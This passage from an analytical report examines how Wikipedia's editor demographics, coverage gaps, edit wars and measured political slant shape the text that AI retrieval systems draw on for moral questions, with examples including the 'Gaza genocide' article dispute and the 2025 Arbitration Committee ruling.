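deff = Σ *tᵢ*² / *sᵢ* = 0.5² / 0.149 + 0.5² / 0.851 ≈ 1.97

Dividing 940 by 1.97 gives an effective sample of about 477, so the pollster's 940 interviews are about as informative as 477 from a balanced sample. For an answer that half the sample gives, the margin of error grows from 3.2 to 4.5 percentage points.

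Correcting for region reduces the effective sample size more than correcting for gender does. If 67.9% of the sample lives in the rich regions that Baker and Al Sawadi list and the target share is one eighth, the design effect is about 2.4. If the gender gap is the same in every region, correcting for both multiplies the two design effects, and the 940 interviews give only as much precision as just under 200 unweighted ones. Counting each woman's answers 3.36 times also doesn't correct for the ways that women who edit Wikipedia may think differently from other women in their countries.

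Still, researchers could at least apply this correction to a survey of editors, but not to an article, because an article doesn't record any individual's view. The page history lists every change and the account that made it, but not what that person thinks about smacking. The editor who added a sentence on paediatricians' objections may be a father who smacks his children and was following the neutrality rule. Another editor may only have moved a comma. A paragraph that twenty people have worked on doesn't contain individual answers that researchers could multiply by 3.36. Weighting also can't add a view that nobody has written into the article.

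A developer could instead label each passage by the view it describes and make the retriever return passages in proportion to each view's share of responses in an opinion survey. This might work for the few moral questions with good surveys, but Wikipedia would then supply only the wording of the views, not their proportions.

### People and places without articles

The gaps that researchers have measured best are in biographies. In September 2023 the English edition had 1,960,452 biographies, of which 385,236, or just under 20%, were about women. A share below 50% is expected, since an encyclopedia covers centuries in which few women could hold office or attend a university. The share is lower, about 12%, in *Encyclopædia Britannica*, which pays its editors.

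Part of the gap comes from the notability rule, under which a subject normally needs significant coverage in independent, reliable sources to have an article. Suppose a field has 1,000 men and 1,000 women of equal achievement, and newspapers and journals have written at length about 100 of the men and 50 of the women. An unbiased editor will find that 150 people qualify, and only a third of them are women. In the best-known case, editors rejected a draft article about the physicist Donna Strickland because its references didn't show significant coverage. She still had no article when she won the Nobel Prize in October 2018, although the two men who shared the prize did.

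Editors add some bias of their own. The sociologist Francesca Tripodi found that in April 2017 women were the subjects of 17% of biographies but 41% of the biographies nominated for deletion, so a woman's biography was about 3.4 times as likely as a man's to be nominated. Bias may not explain all of this difference, because campaigns had recently added many biographies of women, and new articles probably attract more nominations than old ones. PsyPost's *Female biology professors are now more likely to have a Wikipedia page* reports that male academics in sociology, economics and physics were once roughly twice as likely as female ones to have a biography, and that women often needed many more publications to get one. Chemistry World's *Female scientists' pages keep disappearing from Wikipedia*, written during a dispute over deleting the biography of a Black woman chemist, attributes the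 disappearances to a mixture of social pressures, the make-up of the editorship and Wikipedia's bureaucracy.

Missing biographies can affect which moral views Wikipedia treats as significant, even though a model rarely needs a biography to answer a moral question. Wales's rough test for a significant minority view was whether an editor could easily name prominent adherents, and the press and universities largely decide who is prominent. A view whose best advocates were never profiled in a newspaper is therefore more likely to look fringe. Missing articles can also affect the political balance of a whole subject.

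Researchers have repeatedly found that Wikipedia also covers the Global South thinly. Editors have plenty to cite for a French village with a local newspaper, a published history and an entry in a heritage register. A Nigerian town ten times its size may have little in print, and what exists may be hard to find online or in a language that few editors read. Its customs, such as how families settle disputes over inheritance, may be just as poorly documented.

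### What an English-only system misses

A developer who wants a single corpus will probably choose the English edition because it is the largest. The other editions are not translations of it, and can differ even in what they call things. The English article is titled "Falkland Islands", and the Spanish one "Islas Malvinas". Each title is the usual name in its language, so both follow the policy, but in Argentina the name is also part of a territorial claim.

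Language editions can also differ in the balance of views they present. For example, the Persian edition relies on Iranian state media, so the majority view in its article on compulsory headscarves could be the opposite of the one in the English article. Coverage also varies a great deal. Most biographies in the Welsh edition are about women, according to research summarised in The Signpost (2024), the English edition's volunteer newspaper. Yet the Welsh edition's readers are mostly men, even though most Welsh speakers are women, so closing a gap in coverage doesn't necessarily attract the people it was meant to serve.

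Suppose a user in Jakarta asks whether grown children must support their parents. A model that retrieves only English text gets what English-language scholars and journalists have written about Indonesia, which might be one sentence saying that Indonesians value family duty. Indonesian sources are more likely to cover how Indonesians disagree about it: what the law requires, what different religious teachers say, and whether a married daughter owes as much as a son. A system that never searches the Indonesian edition misses any articles that exist only there, the weight that local sources give each side, and the local arguments, which may be what the user most needs.

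Adding more editions creates other problems. Baker and Al Sawadi compared their English articles with 20 from the Arabic edition and found that the Arabic articles had fewer edits, fewer reversals of other people's edits and less debate on the discussion pages. Perhaps the Arabic editors agreed more, or perhaps fewer people were checking, but 20 articles are too few to tell. If fewer people were checking, a passage in Arabic may be closer to local opinion and also more likely to contain one person's uncorrected mistake.

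The developer also has to decide how to combine the editions. If the English article on smacking splits 80/20 against it and another edition splits 30/70, drawing equally on both gives 55/45, which may not match opinion in any country. Choosing the edition by the user's language is better but still rough, because English and Spanish are each the language of many countries, and 55% of readers in the Wikimedia Foundation's survey said they spoke at least two languages fluently. The Russian Wikipedia also has a fork, a copy that other people run and edit separately. The Signpost (2025) covered research into the manipulation of knowledge in the fork. A system that collects Russian encyclopedia text from the open web could retrieve from both without distinguishing them.

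### Women in Red and similar projects

Wikipedia uses red for links to articles that don't exist. In July 2015 volunteers founded Women in Red to turn such links into articles about women, and they produced roughly 175,000 articles in five years. Women's share of English biographies was about 15% when they started and 20% by the end of 2024. Other people wrote many of the new biographies, so the project accounts for only part of the rise. Progress is slow because the total number of biographies is so large. Based on 2023 figures, reaching 50% would take about 1.19 million more biographies of women, or 34 years at the project's early pace, even if nobody added another biography of a man.

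The clearest measurement of the project's effect comes from a census of American biology faculty. Women in Academia Report's *Women Biology Faculty Are More Likely Than Their Male Peers to Have* (2026) describes the census, which covered 2,104 women and 3,721 men with tenured or tenure-track posts at 146 research universities in 2024. It found that 9.36% of the women and 7.47% of the men had a Wikipedia biography. Until 2018, women had been significantly less likely than men to have one. The gap would probably be larger between women and men of equal seniority, because senior people have had more time to become notable and women made up 47% of assistant professors but only 30% of full professors.

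The Signpost (2026) reports that editors affiliated with Women in Red created 78 of the 163 biographies of women in the census that dated from 2015 or later. Students editing for university courses created 13. The census percentages imply about 197 biographies of women in all. Without the 78, only 5.7% of the women would have had a biography, below the men's figure. Other editors would surely have written some of the 78 eventually, so this overstates the project's effect somewhat, but the reversal probably would not have happened by 2024 without it. In 2026, researchers found a similar lead for women among German professors in the German edition, mainly in science and engineering.

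Organised events have measurable effects too. Penn Today's *Bridging Wikipedia's gender gap, one article at a time* describes a study by Langrock and González-Bailón of two groups that hold them, Art+Feminism and 500 Women Scientists. They compared the groups' articles with 8,000 other biographies, including those of male artists and scientists and of athletes and politicians of both sexes. The events produced new articles about women and increased views, according to Annenberg School for Communication's *Bridging Wikipedia's Gender Gap, One Article at a Time*. Articles about men are usually longer and get more views, but the groups' articles reversed that pattern.

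New articles can still be hard to reach. In 2023 researchers found that women were the subjects of 19% of English biographies but 29% of the "orphan" biographies, which no other article links to. Missing links matter less for some AI systems than for human readers. A system that retrieves articles by comparing embeddings of their text can find an orphan as easily as any other article, but a web search engine that ranks pages partly by their links may have more trouble finding it.

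These projects work well because volunteers can list what is missing. For example, a university publishes the names of its professors, so anyone can check which of them have articles. Nobody has a similar list of moral views, so if an article on smacking leaves out the reasons most parents in some country would give for it, no red link shows the gap.

### How far the editors' backgrounds predict the text

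People's backgrounds affect which subjects they choose. StoryData notes that the most active women editors are more likely to write about women, and the research in The Signpost found a similar pattern among readers, with men and women each reading relatively more about their own sex. It is harder to show that background affects the balance of views within an article. In 2015 researchers found that the word "divorced" appeared more than four times as often in English biographies of women as in those of men, which might reflect the editors, their sources or both. A 2020 study of articles on chief executives of large American companies found a bias in favour of women, although men write most of Wikipedia.

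Coverage of biologists is further evidence against a simple link between who edits Wikipedia and what it contains. Coverage of women in that field overtook coverage of men between 2018 and 2022, while the worldwide surveys continued to find that about four in five editors were men. A small, well-organised group changed the encyclopedia's content without much change in who edited it, and a group with worse motives could presumably do the same.

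Some arithmetic shows which imbalances could matter most. Take the extreme case in which editors ignore the neutrality rule and each view gets space in proportion to the number of editors who hold it. With two groups of people, the error in a view's share is

error = (*s* − *t*) × (*a* − *b*)

Here *s* is the first group's share of editors, *t* is its share of the population, and *a* and *b* are the fractions of the first and second groups who hold the view. Suppose 60% of women and 50% of men think smacking is always wrong. Counting only women and men, women are about 15% of editors and half of the population. The error is (0.15 − 0.5) × (0.6 − 0.5), or −3.5 percentage points. The large gender gap among editors has little effect in this example because women and men hold the view at similar rates.

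Suppose that 80% of people in the rich regions think smacking is always wrong and 30% of people elsewhere do. With 67.9% of editors from regions that have an eighth of the population, the error is (0.679 − 0.125) × (0.8 − 0.3), or about 28 points. The opinion figures are invented, but countries do differ far more than the sexes do on many moral questions. Having children could also matter, at least for smacking, and only about a quarter of editors in 2008 were parents, even after Hill and Shaw's correction.

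The neutrality rule should reduce the real errors, since most editors try to follow their sources and those who disagree can correct one another. But the rule can't remove the regional error if the sources come from the same rich countries as the editors. For a model with users worldwide, geography is therefore probably a bigger problem than gender, although researchers have measured it much less.

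## How editing disputes decide which text survives

Editors who accept the neutrality rule can still disagree about the wording it requires. A sentence stays in an article only while other editors leave it alone or fail to win an argument against it. The text a model retrieves therefore depends partly on who joined the argument, how long they kept arguing, and which wording was there first.

### From a revert to the Arbitration Committee

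Suppose the article on smacking calls it "a form of physical discipline", and an editor changes this to "a form of violence against children". Under Wikipedia's consensus policy, editors presume that a change has consensus until someone disputes it. If another editor reverts the change, restoring the earlier text, the two should look for a compromise or discuss the wording on the article's talk page. If they still disagree, they can take the dispute further.

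| Stage | Who may take part | What counts as winning |
|---|---|---|
| Edit and revert | Anyone, unless an administrator has protected the page | Nobody undoes your wording |
| Talk page | Any editor | Others accept your reasons, or nobody objects |
| Third opinion | Two editors in dispute and one outsider | The outsider's advice persuades your opponent, who is free to ignore it |
| Noticeboard | Any editor who follows that policy or subject | Outsiders help the two sides agree |
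| Request for comment | Any editor, after a public notice | Your side has the better arguments under Wikipedia's policies |
| Page protection | An administrator decides | Nobody wins, but the current text stays for now |
| Block or topic ban | Administrators, the community or the Arbitration Committee decide | Your opponent has to leave, but the wording is still open |
| Arbitration | 15 elected editors decide, after others comment | The Committee penalises behaviour and doesn't choose the wording |

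Administrators are experienced editors with extra powers, such as blocking accounts and protecting pages from changes. A block stops someone from editing at all, while a topic ban bars them from one subject. Neither administrators nor the Arbitration Committee settle disputes over content, so no official body can rule on a question such as whether smacking children is violence.

Editors should decide by the quality of the arguments, judged by Wikipedia's policies, rather than by counting votes. In a request for comment, a side with 40 supporters can in principle beat one with 60. In the example, an editor who cites four associations of paediatricians should beat one who points out that most parents disagree, because due weight depends on published sources. Editors may invite others to join a discussion, but inviting only people who agree with them is canvassing, which editors accused Sanger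 of doing.

If a discussion ends without consensus, the article usually keeps the text it had before the disputed change. So if an article already says "physical discipline", editors who prefer "violence" usually need consensus to change it, while those who prefer the current wording only need to prevent consensus. If the first author had written "violence", the advantage would be reversed. Two articles with the same sources and equally divided editors could therefore keep opposite wordings for years. Editors treat titles similarly, returning to the most recent stable one. The main exception is contentious material about living people, which editors often remove when they can't agree.

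### Edit wars

Wikipedia's policy forbids edit warring, in which editors who disagree repeatedly override each other's changes. Being right is no defence. The best-known limit is the three-revert rule, under which nobody may make more than three reverts on one page within 24 hours. Someone who breaks it for the first time usually gets a 24-hour block. The limit applies to each person, so reverts from a second account count towards it. Administrators can also act against slower edit wars, and on some pages they allow only one revert a day.

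The three-revert rule slows disputes down, but it favours the side with more people. Suppose one editor wants "violence" and two want "physical discipline". The lone editor makes the change and then restores it three times, which uses up the day's reverts. The other two can undo all four edits with two reverts each, so their wording stays and neither reaches the limit. An administrator might still treat all three as edit warring, but someone has to report them first, because the software doesn't detect violations.

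Counting reverts is an unreliable way to find edit wars because many reverts only remove vandalism. In *Edit wars in Wikipedia*, Sumi, Yasseri and colleagues (2011) detected about 1,800 reverts in the article on Benjamin Franklin and about 1,300 in the one on euthanasia, although editors had written the Franklin article fairly peacefully. They therefore counted mutual reverts, where each of two editors has reverted the other, and gave more weight to pairs in which both editors were experienced. *Modeling Social Dynamics in a Collaborative Environment* (2014) explains that two experienced editors who keep reverting each other usually have a more serious conflict than two newcomers, or a newcomer and a veteran.

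Yasseri, Sumi and colleagues (2012), in *Dynamics of conflicts in Wikipedia*, used the same measure:

*M* = *E* × Σ min(*Nᵈ*, *Nʳ*)

The sum runs over the pairs of editors who have reverted each other. *Nᵈ* and *Nʳ* are the numbers of edits that the reverted and the reverting editor have made to the article. The smaller number is the pair's weight, so the weight is low if either editor is new to the article, even if they have edited many others. *E* is the number of editors who have been in any mutual revert. The sum leaves out the pair with the highest weight, so a feud between just two people gives an *M* of zero.

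For example, suppose that editors A, B, C and D have made 200, 150, 60 and 2 edits to an article. A has had mutual reverts with B and with C, and B has had them with D. The three pairs score 150, 60 and 2. Without the top pair,

*M* = 4 × (60 + 2) = 248

D could be a vandal who undid another editor's revert. D adds only 2 to the sum but also raises *E* from 3 to 4, and without D the result would be 3 × 60 = 180. So the formula reduces the effect of vandalism without removing it. If a fifth editor with 90 edits has mutual reverts with both A and B, *M* rises to 5 × (60 + 2 + 90 + 90) = 1,210.

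Both papers use a rough cutoff, treating an article as controversial when *M* is above 1,000. Sumi and colleagues read random samples of 30 articles at different values of *M* and judged 18 controversial at about 1,000 and 29 at about 5,600. They also checked the 30 highest-scoring articles in each of five language editions and judged 143 of the 150 controversial. Ranking articles by how often editors had tagged them as disputed found 134 controversial articles. The tags did slightly better in English but worse in Hungarian and Persian, and some fierce disputes, including the one over euthanasia, had no tag.

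### How edit wars end

Edit wars are rare. In January 2010 the English edition had 3.2 million articles, of which only about 12,000 had an *M* above 1,000 and fewer than 100 were above a million. This rarity is less reassuring for moral questions, since the articles that Sumi and colleagues examined as likely conflicts included abortion, homosexuality, euthanasia and gun politics. Yasseri and colleagues found religious and political topics in dispute in every language they studied, whereas football caused large conflicts only in Spanish.

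Most of the controversial articles followed one of two patterns. In some, the fighting sped up, peaked and died away as editors reached a version they could accept. In others it never stopped, and this was true of nearly all the articles with the highest scores. A smaller number alternated between edit wars and calm. In a sample of 44 articles on plain factual subjects, a new edit war began after about 1,300 edits on average. New editors seem to be one cause, because they arrive dissatisfied with a compromise they had no part in.

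Usually only a few editors were fighting. In many articles, the five most active pairs accounted for more than half of *M*. After reading some talk pages, Yasseri and colleagues concluded that debates rarely ended on their merits. Usually an outsider stepped in, people became exhausted or one group plainly outnumbered the other. This is the researchers' impression, not a count, and the data are almost 17 years old. Still, it differs greatly from the consensus policy, under which the better argument should win, and it is consistent with the three-revert rule, which limits reverts per editor and so allows a larger group more of them.

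### When opponents edit the same article

Disputes can also make articles better. In *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds*, Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2017) studied about 230,000 English articles on politics, social issues and science. They scored each editor from −1 (most liberal) to +1 (most conservative), based on how much text the editor had added to articles about American liberalism and American conservatism. They called a group of editors polarised if the variance of its scores was high. A machine-learning model then rated every article on Wikipedia's six-level quality scale, from "stub" to "featured article".

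More polarised groups of editors produced higher-rated articles on politics, social issues and science. The comparison controlled for article length, the number of edits and editors, and the editors' experience. A one-unit rise in polarisation multiplied the odds of a higher rating by about 19 for political articles, 2.1 for social issues and 1.8 for science.

The figure of 19 is for a one-unit rise in variance, which is the difference between a group in which everyone has the same score and a group split evenly between −1 and +1. Across all editors of political articles, the variance was only 0.04. If the regression used the same scale, a rise of 0.04 would multiply the odds by 18.88^0.04, or about 1.12. That effect is modest, and part of it could arise because good articles attract editors from both sides.

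The scores are also noisy. Someone who writes a great deal about conservatism may be one of its critics. To check the scores, Shi and colleagues sent a survey to 500 editors, and 118 replied. The correlation with party identification, based on 28 Americans, was 0.35. Noise of this kind usually weakens a measured relationship instead of creating a false one, so the real effect could be larger than measured.

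The talk pages suggest how the improvement might happen. Compared with the least polarised third of groups, the most polarised third discussed a 5.6% narrower range of topics in a 23.4% more varied vocabulary. They argued more and cited Wikipedia's policies more often, but had fewer abusive outbursts. They seem to have concentrated on the points in dispute and tried many ways of putting them. This fits Gustafson's argument that editors look for better sources when someone challenges a passage.

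However, a high quality rating doesn't mean that an article is balanced. Shi and colleagues also have some evidence on balance. The more editors an article had, the closer those editors' average score was to zero. They compare this with Greenstein and Zhu's earlier work on American political articles, in which more interaction between editors reduced individual biases and made the content more neutral.

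Some of the movement towards zero comes from averaging alone. If editors' scores have a mean of zero and a variance of 0.04, the average for a random group of four is typically about 0.1 from zero, and for a group of 100 about 0.02, even if no editor influences another. A group can also become more moderate because its most extreme member gives up. Suppose five editors have scores of −0.9, −0.2, 0, 0.1 and 0.2, which average −0.16. If the first one leaves, the average becomes 0.025 without anyone changing their mind. Readers may get a more moderate article either way, but if extreme contributors left because the other side outlasted them, the moderation is weaker evidence that the remaining text survived on its merits.

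Representative norms pose a further difficulty because zero on this scale is the midpoint of American politics. An article on smacking children that falls halfway between Democrats and Republicans could still be far from public opinion in Nigeria or Indonesia.

These benefits require opposing editors to take part. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (2023) describes political division among editors of the Serbian Wikipedia as one of that edition's strengths, for much the same reason as Shi and colleagues give. On many moral questions, though, one side hardly edits. If the parents who think smacking is acceptable mostly live in countries with few editors, an editor might add "a form of violence" to the article without a single revert. The article would then have an *M* of zero, as it would if everyone agreed.

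### The "Gaza genocide" article

The dispute over this article went through most of the stages in the table. The article was originally titled "Allegations of genocide in the 2023 Israeli attack on Gaza". In July 2024, after two months of debate, editors renamed it "Gaza genocide". Once that title was stable, anyone who wanted to restore the old one needed a new consensus. In November 2024, editors also added Gaza to the encyclopedia's list of genocides.

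By autumn 2025 the article's opening definition stated the genocide as fact. On October 28 an administrator locked the page until November 4, or until editors had resolved their disputes, according to *Wikipedia co-founder joins editing conflict over the Gaza genocide page*. Wales posted his objection on the talk page on November 2. Gizmodo's *Wikipedia Article on Gaza Genocide Locked Over Alleged Bias* confirms that the page was already locked by then. Al Jazeera's *Why did Wikipedia editor block edits to the ‘Gaza genocide’ page?* (2025) first reported that Wales had locked it himself, and later corrected this.

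Wales wrote that the article required "immediate correction" and was a "particularly egregious" example of a wider problem with neutrality. He proposed his "described or rejected" sentence as the new opening. Other editors criticised his intervention. Both sides had a case under the policies. The article's defenders could point out that a United Nations commission of inquiry, the International Association of Genocide Scholars and several human rights organisations had all concluded that Israel was committing genocide. Wales could reply that governments and academics contested this conclusion, so the article should not state it in Wikipedia's own voice.

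Editors are meant to consider only what people write on Wikipedia itself, so neither Wales's interviews nor the statements of his outside critics had formal weight. NationofChange's *Wikipedia founders face backlash over push to rewrite ‘Gaza genocide’ entry* (2025) reports that in December 2025 more than 40 advocacy organisations urged editors and the Wikimedia Foundation's trustees to reject what they called an attempt at censorship by Wales and Sanger. They also accused the two founders of genocide denial. On the other side, Common Dreams reports that two House Republicans had opened an investigation to identify anonymous editors who had written critically about Israel.

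In November 2026 the article still began with the same definition in Wikipedia's own voice, rather than with Wales's sentence. The rest of the introduction gives more detail about who holds which view. The first paragraph lists the bodies that have recognised the genocide. The last paragraph reports that Israel and its supporters deny it, and that agreement among genocide scholars and international lawyers is growing, although some academics and countries disagree.

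Even with wide press attention, a famous founder could not overrule the editors. This is evidence that the process is independent of him, but not that it reached the right wording. The rule that favours existing text would have helped keep this opening whether or not its defenders had the better argument.

### The 2025 ruling on Israel and Palestine

Nine months before Wales's statement, the Arbitration Committee had tried to calm the disputes over Israel and Palestine. It closed its fifth case on the subject on January 23, 2025, after months of public discussion among hundreds of editors. The Times of Israel's *Edit wars over Israel spur rare ban of 8 Wikipedia editors* reports that the Committee banned eight editors from the subject, six from the pro-Palestinian side and two from the pro-Israel side. Their offences included repeated reverting, closing debates on their own authority, personal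 insults and misrepresenting sources. The Committee did not rule on the content of any article.

Arbitrators also came close to banning one pro-Israel editor from the whole site. Bri (2025), in *Palestine-Israel articles 5 has closed*, reports that they voted 8–6 against the ban and chose a suspended ban instead. Jewish Journal's *Wikipedia’s Supreme Court Topic Bans 8 Editors from Israel-Palestine Area* (2025) says that a complaint within the next 12 months could have brought the suspended ban into force.

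The main new tool was a "balanced editing restriction". An editor under this restriction may make at most a third of their edits in any 30 days on the Arab–Israeli conflict, so 20 edits there require at least 40 elsewhere. Administrators can impose it on people who concentrate heavily on the subject, even if they have broken no other rule. Anyone editing in this area must also have made at least 500 edits over at least 30 days. The Times of Israel describes this requirement as new, but Wikipedia already applied it in 2023. It keeps out accounts created for a single quarrel, as well as people on either side who know the subject well but rarely edit.

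Judging from the six bans against two whether the Committee was biased, or whether the pro-Palestinian side had behaved worse overall, would require knowing how many active editors each side had and how the others behaved. Wikipedia's pro-Israel critics reacted differently to the case. The Anti-Defamation League welcomed the bans and noted that several of the banned editors had argued for downgrading the League as a source. A blogger who tracks editing they consider antisemitic thought the case had proved that the Committee could not stop organised propagandists.

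Because a few editors carry on most edit wars, banning eight people could change the text, though it is harder to predict whether the text will improve. Articles should get more accurate if the bans remove people who misrepresent sources. They could also lose some of the benefit that Shi and colleagues found in mixed groups if one side is left with too few experienced editors. The fight over the "Gaza genocide" article later that year suggests that the ruling did not end the conflict, but the conflict might have been worse without it.

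### One version at one moment

A retrieval system normally fetches one version of an article's text. The talk page, the history of reverts and the record of which editors have left or been banned are stored separately. As Semafor notes, a claim on Wikipedia can become an established fact once chatbots draw on it, and chatbot users are even less likely to see the dispute than Wikipedia's readers.

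Splitting articles into passages makes this worse. If a user asks whether Israel is committing genocide in Gaza, a retriever might return the article's first paragraph, which states the article's conclusion and names the bodies that support it, or the last paragraph of the introduction, which covers Israel's denial and the disagreement among academics. A model that follows its sources closely could give noticeably different answers from these two passages, even though both come from the same article on the same day.

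During an edit war, the text a system retrieves also depends on when it fetches the page. Suppose supporters of "violence" take 50 minutes on average to notice and undo the wording "physical discipline", while their opponents take 10 minutes to undo "violence". Until someone runs out of reverts, "physical discipline" is in the article for an average of 50 minutes of every hour, and a system that fetches the page at a random moment gets it five times out of six. That proportion depends on how closely each side watches the page, not on how many people or sources support either wording.

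Page protection stops editors from switching an article back and forth between versions, but it can preserve whichever version was in place when it began. A developer who copies Wikipedia during a week of protection and doesn't refresh the copy for six months will keep serving that version long after editors have replaced it. The hourly files and live streams that Wikimedia Enterprise sells avoid this delay, but they also pass on short-lived versions.

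Developers could give the model some of the missing information. Wikipedia's page histories are public, and *M* can be calculated in any language because it doesn't depend on what the edits mean. A system could attach a warning to passages from articles with a high *M*, or fetch the rival wordings and show the model both. But *M* is too crude for this because it describes a whole article and practically never falls, so a dispute that editors settled in 2012 would still trigger the warning. Counting recent mutual reverts of the retrieved paragraph would work better. Even then, the warning would show only that some editors disagree, and a paragraph whose opponents never edit Wikipedia would get no warning.

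## Measuring political slant in the articles

By most measures, English Wikipedia articles lean slightly left of the midpoint of American politics. Researchers have used three main methods to measure this slant, and each can rate an article as slanted even when the article follows Wikipedia's neutrality rule.

| Method | What it measures | How a neutral article could score as slanted |
|---|---|---|
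| Phrase index | How often an article uses phrases typical of one party's politicians | Its subject has a name that one party uses more, such as "civil rights" |
| Sentiment attached to names | How favourable the text around a person's name is | It reports that a politician went to prison |
| Ratings of cited sources | The political lean of the outlets an article cites | It cites a newspaper with liberal readers for a football result |

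### Partisan phrases

Greenstein and Zhu (2012), in *Is Wikipedia Biased?*, used an index that the economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro had built for newspapers. Gentzkow and Shapiro searched the 2005 record of speeches in Congress for phrases that members of one party used much more than members of the other, and kept 1,000 of them. Democrats, for example, tend to say "estate tax" where Republicans say "death tax". In simplified form, an article's score is

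slant = Σ *wₚ* *fₚ*

Here *fₚ* is how often phrase *p* appears and *wₚ* is its weight, which is negative for Democratic phrases and positive for Republican ones. If "estate tax" had a weight of −0.02 and "death tax" had a weight of +0.03, an article that used "estate tax" four times and "death tax" once would score −0.08 + 0.03 = −0.05. An article with none of the 1,000 phrases scores zero.

In January 2011 the English edition had 70,668 articles on American politics, by Greenstein and Zhu's count, and about 60% of them contained none of the index's phrases. These articles might be neutral, or the index might be unable to measure them. Greenstein and Zhu mostly left them out. The other 28,382 had an average slant of −0.09, with a standard deviation of 0.28. Counting the articles without phrases as zero brings the average to only about −0.04. Kellogg Insight's *Is Wikipedia Biased?* reports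 that Greenstein, based on follow-up studies, thinks the articles without phrases are probably neutral. That seems reasonable for party politics, but less so for moral questions. An article could argue throughout that smacking is wrong without using a single phrase that was common in Congress in 2005.

Some of the most disputed subjects scored close to zero, including abortion (0.02) and gun control (−0.03). Articles on trade averaged 0.06 and those on civil rights −0.16. But "civil rights" was one of the most strongly Democratic phrases on the list, so part of that lean may come from the subject. Greenstein and Zhu reduced the weights of the most extreme phrases to limit this problem.

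The average slant was −0.53 in 2002, −0.10 in 2005 and −0.07 in 2010, so most of the decline came in the encyclopedia's first few years. Revisions to existing articles explain only a small part of this decline. Articles from 2002 began with an average slant of −0.53 and still averaged −0.29 eight years later, while articles from 2004 onwards began with averages between −0.03 and −0.05. Only 27 of the 70,668 articles moved from a strong lean one way to a strong lean the other way between their first and last versions.

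New articles can move the average slant closer to zero without changing the old ones. For example, 3,000 old articles with a slant of −0.5 and 27,000 new ones with a slant of −0.04 have an average of about −0.09. A model that retrieves one of the old articles still gets that article's slant, not the average.

### The comparison with Britannica

A score of −0.09 is hard to interpret without a comparison. *Do Experts or Crowd-Based Models Produce More Bias?* (Greenstein and Zhu, 2018) therefore matched 3,918 Wikipedia articles on American politics with *Encyclopædia Britannica* articles on the same subjects, all from June 2012. At least one of the phrases appeared in 73% of the Wikipedia articles and 34% of the Britannica ones.

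Much of this difference comes from article length. The Wikipedia articles averaged 4,113 words and the Britannica ones 1,778, so the phrases had more chances to appear in Wikipedia. After controlling for length, Greenstein and Zhu found that Wikipedia's articles were more Democratic by about 0.01, which is tiny compared with the standard deviation of 0.28 in their earlier study. Measured per word, Wikipedia was slightly closer to neutral than Britannica. The per-word result is more relevant to a retriever that returns a few paragraphs instead of whole articles.

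The difference between the two encyclopedias also shrank as editors revised an article more, which fits the evidence that opposing editors can moderate each other. But doubling the number of revisions moved an article only about 0.01 closer to neutral.

Greenstein and Zhu also checked whether the index was measuring articles' subjects rather than their wording. For example, the list of phrases includes "Saddam Hussein", a name that an article on the Iraq War can hardly avoid. They had a copy editor review all 1,000 phrases, and the editor found alternatives for 638. The results were similar with only those 638, so the small difference from Britannica seems to be partly a matter of wording. Neither study covers articles written after 2012.

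### Sentiment attached to names

The Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank, published *Is Wikipedia Politically Biased?* (Rozado, 2024). Rozado searched an October 2022 copy of English Wikipedia for paragraphs mentioning 1,628 politically charged terms, mostly names of politicians, journalists and news organisations. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 then labelled up to 200 paragraphs per term as positive, neutral or negative towards the term. Rozado scored these labels as 1, 0 and −1 and averaged them.

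Names on the right had more negative average scores than names on the left. This was true of American presidents, members of Congress, governors, Supreme Court justices and journalists, and of prime ministers in several Western countries. Paragraphs about people on the right also expressed anger and disgust more often, and joy less often. Rozado calls the overall tendency mild to moderate, although for most groups the gap was substantial relative to the spread of scores within the group. There was no meaningful gap for British members of parliament or American think tanks.

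In October 2025, Hot Air's *Political Bias at Wikipedia and in AI* presented these findings as coming from a new study, but the sentence it quotes is from the 2024 report. The article therefore doesn't add a second, independent result.

The method's main weakness is that its scores reflect both how editors write and what they write about. Johnson, Liou and colleagues point out that sentiment analysis usually can't tell a neutral account of someone's death from a hostile account of something harmless. The sentence "A court convicted the senator of fraud" is negative towards the senator but contains no loaded words. If 40 of a senator's 200 paragraphs mention the conviction this way, the senator's average score is 0.2 lower than it would be if those paragraphs were labelled neutral.

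Rozado's check of the method shows the same problem. Paragraphs on Nelson Mandela came out positive and those on Joseph Goebbels negative, as they should if the labels are accurate. But an impartial article on Goebbels would also get negative labels, because of what he did. Rozado told the model to judge how the text used each name, not what the person said. This helps keep angry quotations from affecting the label, but a reported criminal conviction can still make it negative. Johnson, Liou and colleagues recommend comparing an article's language with that of the sources it cites, which would show whether editors made the account harsher. Rozado did not make this comparison.

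If editors simply disliked the right, we would expect a gap for British politicians too, but Rozado found none. He suggests that British politics is less polarised, and adds that people who share a name with a politician may have blurred the results.

### The overlap with OpenAI's models

Rozado also looked for the same associations in text-embedding-3-large, an OpenAI embedder. Rozado first trained word2vec, a simple embedder for single words, on Wikipedia alone, and measured how close each political name was to 878 positive and 878 negative words. Rozado then repeated the measurement with the OpenAI model. The two sets of results had a mild to moderate correlation.

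Rozado thinks that Wikipedia probably influenced OpenAI's model. OpenAI has acknowledged training earlier models on Wikipedia, and the 2022 articles predate the model, so they can't have picked up their associations from it. But Rozado accepts that newspapers and books may have shaped both Wikipedia and the model. Rozado also notes that language models seem to show strong political preferences only after developers fine-tune them, which suggests that training text is not the main cause of a chatbot's lean.

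An embedder doesn't write ChatGPT's answers, but its associations could affect which passages a retrieval system finds. Rozado did not test that.

### The newspapers that articles cite

Yang and Colavizza (2022), in *Polarization and reliability of news sources in Wikipedia*, studied 29.3 million citations in the English edition as of May 2020. They took each outlet's political score from the Media Bias Monitor, which uses data on the outlet's Facebook followers. Very liberal followers count as −2, liberal ones as −1, moderates as 0, conservatives as 1 and very conservative ones as 2. An outlet whose followers divide 20/35/25/15/5 across these groups scores

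−2(0.20) − 1(0.35) + 0(0.25) + 1(0.15) + 2(0.05) = −0.50

This is almost exactly the average that Yang and Colavizza found for Wikipedia's citations, −0.51. The typical citation thus goes to an outlet with more liberal readers than conservative ones, but not to one that only liberals read.

Yang and Colavizza could score only 4.9 million of the citations (16.6%) for political slant. Most of the others are to books, journals and websites that aren't news outlets. They estimate that 8.9 million of the citations are to news, so the scores cover at most about 55% of those.

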